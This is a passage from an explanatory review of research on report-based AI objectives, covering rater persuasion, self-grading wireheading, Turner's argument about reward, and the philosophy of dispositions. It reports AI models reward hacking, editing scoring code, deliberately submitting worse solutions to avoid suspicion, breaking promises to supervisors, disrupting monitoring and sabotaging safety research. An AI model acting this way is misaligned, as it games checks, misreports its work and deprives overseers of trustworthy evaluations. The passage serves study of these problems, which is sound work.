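$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps that count, and θ_t is the person's state of mind at step t. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time has roughly this objective, since each click depends on the user's state of mind at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing scores −100, because Bob judges it by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher once H reaches 3. The system then does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have objected at the start.

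The paper proves a general result for cases in which the person can change only once, irreversibly, and nothing happens by chance. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change. The reward lost in changing the person is limited, while the gain keeps adding up.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it would not prevent every kind of influence. A system that looks only one step ahead has more reason to use clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives, most of which resemble objectives already in use or in the literature.

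| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping them do better than that |
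| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system does not affect how they develop | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option |

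Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or persuaded them, that effect counts in its favour.

A system can change a person even when its objective uses only that person's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to wish he had never started.

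These are toy examples with known preferences, chosen to show that each objective can fail. They do not show how often each would fail with real users, which depends partly on how easily AI systems can change people.

### How far AI systems move opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did.

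| Human persuaders | Shift relative to control (points) | Further shift by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

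The results on accuracy are more worrying for anyone who relies on raters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a rater usually gives a score as soon as they finish reading, so a temporary change is enough to raise the reward. Fading matters more for a system that would have to keep a person's standards low for months.

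Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower kind of influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

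Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. These arguments are less reassuring about paid raters, whose job is to read the system's output and score it. Raters are more like the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment than like a voter who can close the chat window.

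In both experiments, the researchers set the systems up to persuade, and neither experiment trained a system on the reports of the people it was talking to. The results therefore show what such systems can do, but not whether training on ratings would lead them to do it. Both experiments also measured opinions about policy, and a rater who can run a program or look up a quotation has evidence that may be harder to argue away. But the covert chatbot had to wait for one topic to come up, whereas a system optimizing for good ratings could use any topic. A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people, like the 2% in the therapy experiment.

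### Models that grade themselves

If a system's own verdict sets its reward, it does not have to persuade anyone. Africa and Ting (2026) studied this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the source of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes.

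Africa and Ting first show when wireheading is the best policy. Suppose that an action is always available that earns the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Taking the maximum reward at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Working honestly for one step and taking the maximum afterwards is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

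$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r$$

which is always positive. So honest work is never the best choice, however much or little the future counts.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the "Control" condition, the reward came from an external measure of quality. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In "Selfgrade", the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

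On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its measured quality was about 0.05. With external rewards, both reward and quality were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so the models overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it. On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

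ROUGE, the external measure for summaries, scores how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from comparing two different scales. The gap between the conditions is better evidence, though it can grow either because grades rise or because summaries get worse.

Both can happen in training. Each update changes how the model answers and how it grades, so a high grade reinforces the answer that came before it, good or bad. The model may also come to give the same summary a higher grade than before. Even so, self-grading did not always destroy performance. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

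Taking the grade out of the reward removed the direct incentive to inflate grades in these experiments. Africa and Ting warn that this might not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

### Needs that a button can satisfy

One proposed protection is to limit how much reward a system can get from any one source. A hungry person gains from eating only until they are full, and a reward that levels off in the same way should give a system little reason to go to extremes. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested such a reward in DoorKey, a simulated grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

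The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Metoyer adds the squares of the three needs to get the total drive, and rewards the agent for reducing it:

$$D(h)=h_{1}^{2}+h_{2}^{2}+h_{3}^{2}, \qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

The agent also gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and the reward is higher the sooner it gets there. In some runs it has a tamper action that sets all three needs to zero.

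Metoyer classes this as tampering with the input to the reward function, because the formula stays the same. But the needs also work like an observer's state, because the same event gets a different report depending on their level. Picking up the key is worth about 0.25 when the relevant need is at 0.5, and almost nothing just after a reset.

The agent cannot earn much by tampering. Over an episode, the rewards for reducing the drive add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate values cancel. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that on each, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75. When tampering was available, the best routes he found used it once or twice, still reached the goal, and returned at least 1.46 after discounting.

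Agents trained with a standard algorithm called PPO did much worse. With the tamper action, they learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents that failed in DoorKey earned about 0.7 in total, nearly all of it from keeping their needs low.

The agents' choices among the seven available actions stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they pressed the button less often than chance, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to press it obsessively. Metoyer has an explanation that he has not tested. An agent choosing at random would press the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which is probably enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. It then has little left to gain from the needs except by timing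 its presses better, and the frequent small rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Tampering also removes useful guidance. Normally the agent's needs provide reward for picking up the key and opening the door, both necessary to reach the goal, but these steps earn very little reward when the needs are already low. The loss of guidance cannot be the whole explanation, since agents with no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, solved the task in 11 of 20 runs under one setting of the algorithm. Agents with needs they could reset solved it in 1 of 20 runs under the same setting.

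A large enough penalty for the tamper action fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents solved 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 they solved all 20. Metoyer had predicted that they would solve only 3 at the higher penalty. The experiments cover two small environments and one learning algorithm, so the right penalty elsewhere could be very different.

The policy that earns the most reward abandons the task in Africa and Ting's model but completes the task in Metoyer's environment. A designer who had worked out only the highest-reward policy in Metoyer's environment would have expected its reward to be safe, but the agents failed.

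### Which changes to an observer are legitimate?

A course that teaches raters to spot errors and an attempt to manipulate them can both change the reports they give on the same evidence, and the mathematics may not distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence on Bob in their example can seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. For example, a system might get a reluctant man to take up the piano, which he then comes to love.

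When someone can independently check which answers are right, accuracy is an obvious criterion. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| Rater | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 54 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After a course on spotting errors | 54 | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| After persuasion by the system | 58 | 34 | 92 | 36 |

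The course makes the rater more accurate, while the persuasion makes them less accurate. The change in total approval would be a poor test of this, since a course for raters who were too harsh would rightly raise approval too. A better test has to count both wrong answers approved and right answers rejected. The persuaded rater approves more of the right answers too, so counting only the rejected ones would make persuasion look like an improvement.

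Warnings should also be tested for whether they improve raters' judgment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views resisted it better than people who read no warning. That resistance would be useful to a rater facing a misleading system. But if a warning made raters discount true and false claims equally, they would approve less without judging any better.

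Accuracy cannot be the only criterion for whether a change to a rater is legitimate. A system might frighten a rater into being more careful, and most people would object to that however good the ratings became. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses this process by deceiving them. On this view the course is legitimate because a rater can examine each supposed error and disagree.

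Telling people that an AI system will try to persuade them can partly test whether it changes their beliefs by teaching or by trickery. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants in advance that the system would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief still fell by about 9 points. The effect was much weaker when the system had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Because the effect survived disclosure and depended on evidence, it looks more like teaching than trickery.

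Hackenburg and colleagues' results show the limits of this test. Their AI systems also gave reasons that people were free to reject, but the participants could rarely tell which claims were false. A conversation contained 37 claims in about 14 minutes, which would have left participants about 23 seconds to check each one. To inspect a reason in practice, a rater needs time and a way to look things up.

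Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that human values are malleable. Forbidding any change to what raters value might seem safer, but on this view it misunderstands people. People replace old values, add new ones and refine those they have. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and cannot have considered every situation in advance. They will therefore meet situations about which they have no view, and forming one changes their values.

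A critic could reply that the person is only working out what their deeper, fixed values imply. Ammann answers that this reply could explain any change, because one can always invent a deeper value after the fact. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or to favour a strong state that keeps order, and the early feeling does not seem to determine which. The dispute may not matter much to a designer, because on either view the same person, shown the same evidence, can come to give a different report. The argument shows that some change is unavoidable, but not which changes are legitimate.

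It does help with threats. Ammann sets aside cases in which somebody acts against their values at gunpoint, because their values have not changed. The robot that threatens its owner's record collection is a similar case. The owner gives the maximum reward while still thinking the housework is bad, so one can object to the threat without deciding which values the owner ought to have.

For real changes of mind, Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

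$$EU_{\theta}(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where EU is the expected total reward, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and θ ranges over every state of mind the person could reach. A course on spotting errors could pass, since a rater who wants to be accurate has reason to welcome it both before and after. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist fails, because the original Bob objects. The test is demanding, since a rater who disliked all correction could rule out even a good course.

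The criteria also apply in different cases. Accuracy doesn't help when nobody can check the verdict independently, as with jokes. If a literature course permanently changes which poems a reader finds moving, for example, the designer can still ask whether the reader knew what the course was for, could reject what it taught, and would have chosen it beforehand.

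## Whether training on reports produces a system that aims at reports

Training a system with button presses doesn't necessarily make it pursue button presses. After enough training, the apricot system might aim at apricots on the plate, at presses, or at the signal that a press sends. It might also aim at none of these and only have habits that led to presses during training. The causal diagrams show what a system can gain if it already aims at its reward, so how well they describe trained systems depends on whether training produces that aim.

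In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Citing the AI researcher Alex Turner, they note that a model can earn high reward without doing this.

### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that trained systems will not, in general, make reward their main goal. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the PPO algorithm in Metoyer's experiments. The simplest of these methods changes a network's weights after each action by

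$$\Delta\varphi = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_{\varphi}\log\pi_{\varphi}(a\mid o)$$

Here φ stands for the weights, α is the step size, and R is the reward that followed action a on observation o. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R only multiplies the update, so the network need not receive R as an input or represent it.

Turner's example is a robot that earns reward for putting litter in a bin. The argument runs as follows.

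1. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.
2. While the robot bins litter, those computations mostly concern the litter, the bin and how to move its arm. They do not concern reward.
3. Training therefore builds up something like a desire for litter to be in bins.
4. If the robot later learns that a button controls its reward, it judges the plan of pressing the button by the desires it already has. Pressing the button bins no litter, and the reward would strengthen button-pressing, so the robot would bin less litter in future.
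5. The robot therefore leaves the button alone.

Turner argues that a system need not aim at reward just because training selects for systems that get high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Training also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it explores every option, including ones that no sensible system would try.

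The reply about selection works only if training always rewards the intended result and nothing else, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader rewards correct work on 97 of 100 training tasks and a particular error on each of the other three. A system that aims at correct work earns 97 rewards, while one that aims at the grader's approval earns all 100. Training slightly favours the second system. It would equally favour a system that aims at correct work but has learned to make the three rewarded errors, so the extra reward does not determine which of these two systems training will produce.

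The second premise has a more serious problem, which Turner now acknowledges. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that pursue high scores. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. Turner considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will come to seek reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce such a system.

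### The button and the wire

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align possible future AI systems that learn as the brain does, agrees that such systems need not want reward itself. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he separates the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the value function, which the system learns and uses to judge its plans. Training pulls the value function towards the reward function, but the two can still differ on things the system has never tried. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug, even though their brains would register a large reward if they took it, because they judge the plan by what they value now.

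Byrnes expects a system to want noticeable things that have tended to come just before reward, which can include the press of a reward button. A system that sees the button pressed before each reward will probably want presses, and will take control of the button if it can. It may not want to open the wall and send a signal down the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring, because it would see this as damaging something it cares about. But if it did tamper with the wire once, reward would follow, its value function would change, and it would want to do so again.

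One critic finds this balance too delicate, arguing that a slightly less capable system might be content with videos of the button being pressed, while a slightly more capable one might trace the wire back to the reward. Byrnes answers that the videos would lose their appeal once no reward followed them, and that understanding how to get a reward is different from wanting it.

This account makes Turner's conclusion less reassuring for designers. In the apricot example, both the apricot and the press come before the signal, so a system could learn to want either. The press is the more reliable predictor, because it precedes reward even when the fruit is wax. A system could therefore be indifferent to its reward signal, as Turner predicts, and still have a report-based objective.

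A designer might try to freeze the system's desires before they fit the reward function too closely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also by Byrnes, explains why this is hard. If desires keep updating, they come to match the reward function's errors as well as its intended content, and a system that depends on human feedback may learn to force people to give it. If desires are frozen early, they depend on the order in which the system happened to learn things, and the system must extend its early concepts to new situations without further correction. An apricot system frozen early might never learn that wax works just as well, but it might think that any small orange fruit is an apricot.

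Byrnes favours pausing the updates selectively, and he thinks human compassion works in roughly this way. People learn what suffering is like from others in front of them. They do not unlearn their concern when those others are out of sight, even though ignoring distant suffering brings no punishment. He does not know how to build this into an AI system. His argument is also more about brain-like systems than today's language models, which get much of their behaviour from imitating human text.

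### Early experiments on language models

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues ran an early test of Turner's prediction at Anthropic. They tried to lead the language model Claude in stages from sycophancy to rewriting its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts as evidence for his view. The low rate is evidence that the model had no strong desire for the reward signal. But it is little evidence about whether the model wanted a grader's approval, because a model with that aim might never think of editing a reward function. The few cases of tampering also don't show why the model tampered.

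Exploiting the tests themselves is much more common. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, such as by changing the scoring code. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one research task. It was over 43 times as common in the set containing that task as in the large set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

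The model seemed to know that it was cheating. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for five versions of one task, each run 20 times.

| Addition to the task's instructions | Runs in which the model planned to reward hack |
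|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, differences of this size could easily be chance. The results make it hard to explain the cheating as a misunderstanding, but they fit either a habit or an aim. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its score in these tests, so it must have learned the behaviour in training. On a programming-contest task, the model often wrote code to read the answers from its files, although the files contained no answers. This fits a habit well, but a system that aimed at a high score would do the same if it wrongly expected to find answers there.

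People who took METR's tests earned more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. An incentive to raise a score therefore does not always lead people to pursue the score at the expense of the task, although METR adds that they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

Learning to reward hack can also change behaviour that no grader rewards. In November 2025, according to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward hack in training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Sabotaging safety research does not raise a score on a programming task, so neither an aim of getting good reports nor a narrow habit of exploiting tests explains the result well. The models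 seem to have learned something broader about how to behave.

Anthropic reduced the problem by telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model could then earn reward from an exploit while following its instructions. Researchers do not fully understand why this helps, and it does not always work. But the result supports one part of Turner's argument, because it suggests that similar exploits and rewards can produce different dispositions depending on how the model interprets its behavior.

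### Newer models

Models released in 2026 go to greater lengths to get good scores. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Rogero also describes agents that found new routes to online answers after developers blocked the usual routes. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

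These agents adapted when somebody blocked the usual route, whereas a simple habit would have failed. Adapting in this way is roughly what makes a system an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The agents seem to have been pursuing something, at least within a task. They may have been pursuing a high score, or they may have been trying to "solve the task" in a sense that training had broadened to include finding the answers. One analysis that Rogero cited found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and it suggests that they often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

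A case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, is harder to explain in this way. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious to an observer. This is a single episode, but the model's written reasoning was about the observer's verdict, not the task.

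Evidence from models' internals is less anecdotal. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompts did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, which would be surprising if the model had only habits that did not depend on information about graders.

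A model can also think about its grader for harmless reasons, as a student may think about an examiner to work out what a vague question means. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. According to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical discussion of this work, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same period.

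### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the developers and grader agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents to make them believe that the grader and developers disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain feature and the developers preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

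Let G_f mean that the grader prefers feature f, and D_¬f that the developers prefer its opposite. If P is the share of runs in which the model's work has feature f, the measure is

$$P(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - P(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. A model that acts out of habit, regardless of what anyone prefers, gives a result of zero. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that users like it too, and do it for their sake.

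Most of the tests used matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

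They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a stage of training before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. This increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work.

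| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, so a fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would not explain its results. A second task, about falsifying records, gave a similar pattern.

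Training that rewards exploits seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the test files. On one question of style, the first model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The second shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

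This is the best evidence so far that training on reports can produce a system whose aims involve its observer. The models followed the grader's standards over the developers', but the experiment did not test whether they would deceive the grader about meeting those standards. A model that finishes a task because it predicts that the grader wants it finished still brings about a state of the world, even if its developers would rather it had kept its promise. A fully report-based objective would be met equally well if the grader wrongly believed that the task was finished.

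The o3 results also come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two of those checkpoints, probably because of its safety training. But METR's examples of reward hacking come from the released model, so that training did not eliminate the behaviour.

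### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

To find out what a system aims at, researchers have to test it in situations where the report does not match the world state in ways that never occurred in training. In the apricot example, three such situations would distinguish most of the possibilities.

| New situation | Wants apricots | Wants presses | Wants the reward signal | Has only habits |
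|---|---|---|---|---|
| The watcher now presses the button only for wax fruit | Supplies real fruit | Supplies wax fruit | Supplies wax fruit | Supplies whatever it supplied before |
| The system can send the signal without a press | Supplies real fruit | Still seeks a press | Sends the signal | Supplies whatever it supplied before |
| The watcher has left for good and the button is disconnected | Supplies real fruit | Presses the button itself | Looks for another way to send the signal | Supplies whatever it supplied before |

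The table assumes that the system understands each new situation. In all three situations, a system that supplied real fruit out of habit would look like one that aims at apricots, so researchers would also have to change what it takes to supply them, for instance by moving the fruit bowl. Højmark and colleagues' experiments are closest to the first situation, and Denison and colleagues' to the second. Turner proposes a strict version of the second test. He would accept that he was wrong if a system with ordinary training chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

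A system may also want approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. Højmark and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. The two motives might lead to different behavior in the third situation, where approval no longer brings any benefit.

More training may not help distinguish the hypotheses. *Reward Function Design*, by Byrnes, points out that punishing a system for lying gives it the same signal as punishing it for getting caught. If it then stops lying whenever somebody might notice, its record will be consistent with having learned either to be honest or to avoid getting caught.

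Capable models may also recognise an artificial conflict as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences directly in a prompt, one model reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with the users, so it wrote the same code an honest model would have written.

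## Objectives about what an observer would report

One way to repair a report-based objective is to specify what an observer would report under suitable conditions. Dispositionalists treat color similarly, asking how the white patch would look to ordinary viewers in daylight rather than how it looks under the spotlight. The objective would then be a plate for which a suitable observer, with a clear view and no reason to fear the robot, would press the button, rather than an actual button press.

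This excludes several of the shortcuts. A photograph in front of the plate no longer meets the objective, because a watcher with a clear view would see the plate itself. A press by the robot's arm doesn't count as one by the watcher. A good wax apricot still meets the objective, unless the suitable conditions include cutting the fruit open. The new objective also depends on what somebody would do in a situation that may never arise, and philosophers have found it hard to define dispositions in those terms.

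### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

The obvious definition of a disposition is that a thing has it if the thing would respond in a certain way to a certain test. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis:

$$x \text{ is disposed to give } r \text{ in response to } s \iff (x \text{ undergoes } s \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; x \text{ gives } r)$$

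The boxed arrow means that if the first thing were to happen, the second would happen too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes an earlier attempt by Rudolf Carnap to avoid using "would". His rule was that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that is never put into water is soluble.

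Lewis credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting the simple analysis. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor touches it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if testing for it would remove it. The table gives other ways a test result can fail to match the disposition.

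| Type of case | Example | Does it have the disposition? | Would it respond if tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkish disposition | A live wire that a machine makes dead at a touch | Yes | No |
| Finkish lack | A dead wire that a machine makes live at a touch | No | Yes |
| Mask | A fragile glass in packing material | Yes | No |
| Mimic | A tough styrofoam dish, near a man who hates the sound it makes when struck and tears up any dish he hears | No | Yes |

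A defender of the simple analysis might say that the machine needs time to react, and that the wire would respond in the meantime. Lewis answers that some responses take time too. A fast circuit breaker can cut the current before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone.

Another defence is that the protected thing lacks the disposition. Lewis replies with a sorcerer who intends to make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it, so it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, which are certainly fragile. If a thing's dispositions depend only on its own make-up and the laws of nature, the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.

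Some philosophers reject that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. On this view, the simple analysis always gives the right answer if one describes the test precisely enough.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis keeps the "would" but adds a condition. On his account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it now has some property of its own, B, that would combine with the blow to break it, provided the glass kept B long enough to finish breaking. B and the blow must be enough to cause the breaking without any other property of the glass. The sorcerer's glass is disposed to break because its molecular structure would cause it to break when struck if the sorcerer left that structure alone. The dead wire is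 not disposed to conduct, because it would conduct only by gaining a property that it now lacks.

The test needs to hold only B fixed. Lewis considers a simpler version that holds the glass's entire make-up fixed, but a glass whose make-up could not change at all would not bend, vibrate or crack when struck, so it would not break either.

The reformed analysis handles finks, but seems not to handle masks or mimics. The packed glass would keep its structure and still not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that gives it its distinctive sound, and that structure would help cause its destruction. Lewis deals with these cases by specifying the test and the response more carefully. The test for fragility can exclude packing, and the response can be limited to breaking by a direct and standard process, which excludes destruction by the angry man. He adds that some concepts don't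 require a direct and standard process. For example, HIV is a lethal virus, although it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

According to the encyclopedia, there is a tension here. Lewis uses identical glasses to argue that the sorcerer's glass is fragile. But if packing stops a glass from being disposed to break when struck, then a packed glass and an identical unpacked one have different dispositions, so dispositions depend on more than a thing's own make-up.

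Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, approaches the problem with causal models. A structural equation states how one variable depends on others for every combination of their values, so it contains many "would" claims. In Friend's example, the simple analysis of buoyancy requires only that an object would rise if someone placed it in a liquid. A brick that a fishing line is already pulling upwards meets this requirement. Friend's equation rules out the brick because it also requires that the object would not rise outside a liquid. Handling masks and mimics requires further changes to the equation, including a reference to the underlying process.

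### Plates that change when somebody looks

Similar cases arise for an objective about what a watcher would report. Suppose a robot keeps its only apricot in a drawer and puts it on the plate whenever it hears footsteps. At any time of day, a watcher who looked would see an apricot and press the button, yet the plate is nearly always empty. The robot corresponds to the electro-fink and the plate to the dead wire.

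For some purposes, it would be enough for a condition to hold only when someone is there to observe it. A hallway lamp, for example, can stay off until someone walks in. But if a robot hung a fire extinguisher on the wall only when it heard the safety inspector, the extinguisher might be missing when a fire started.

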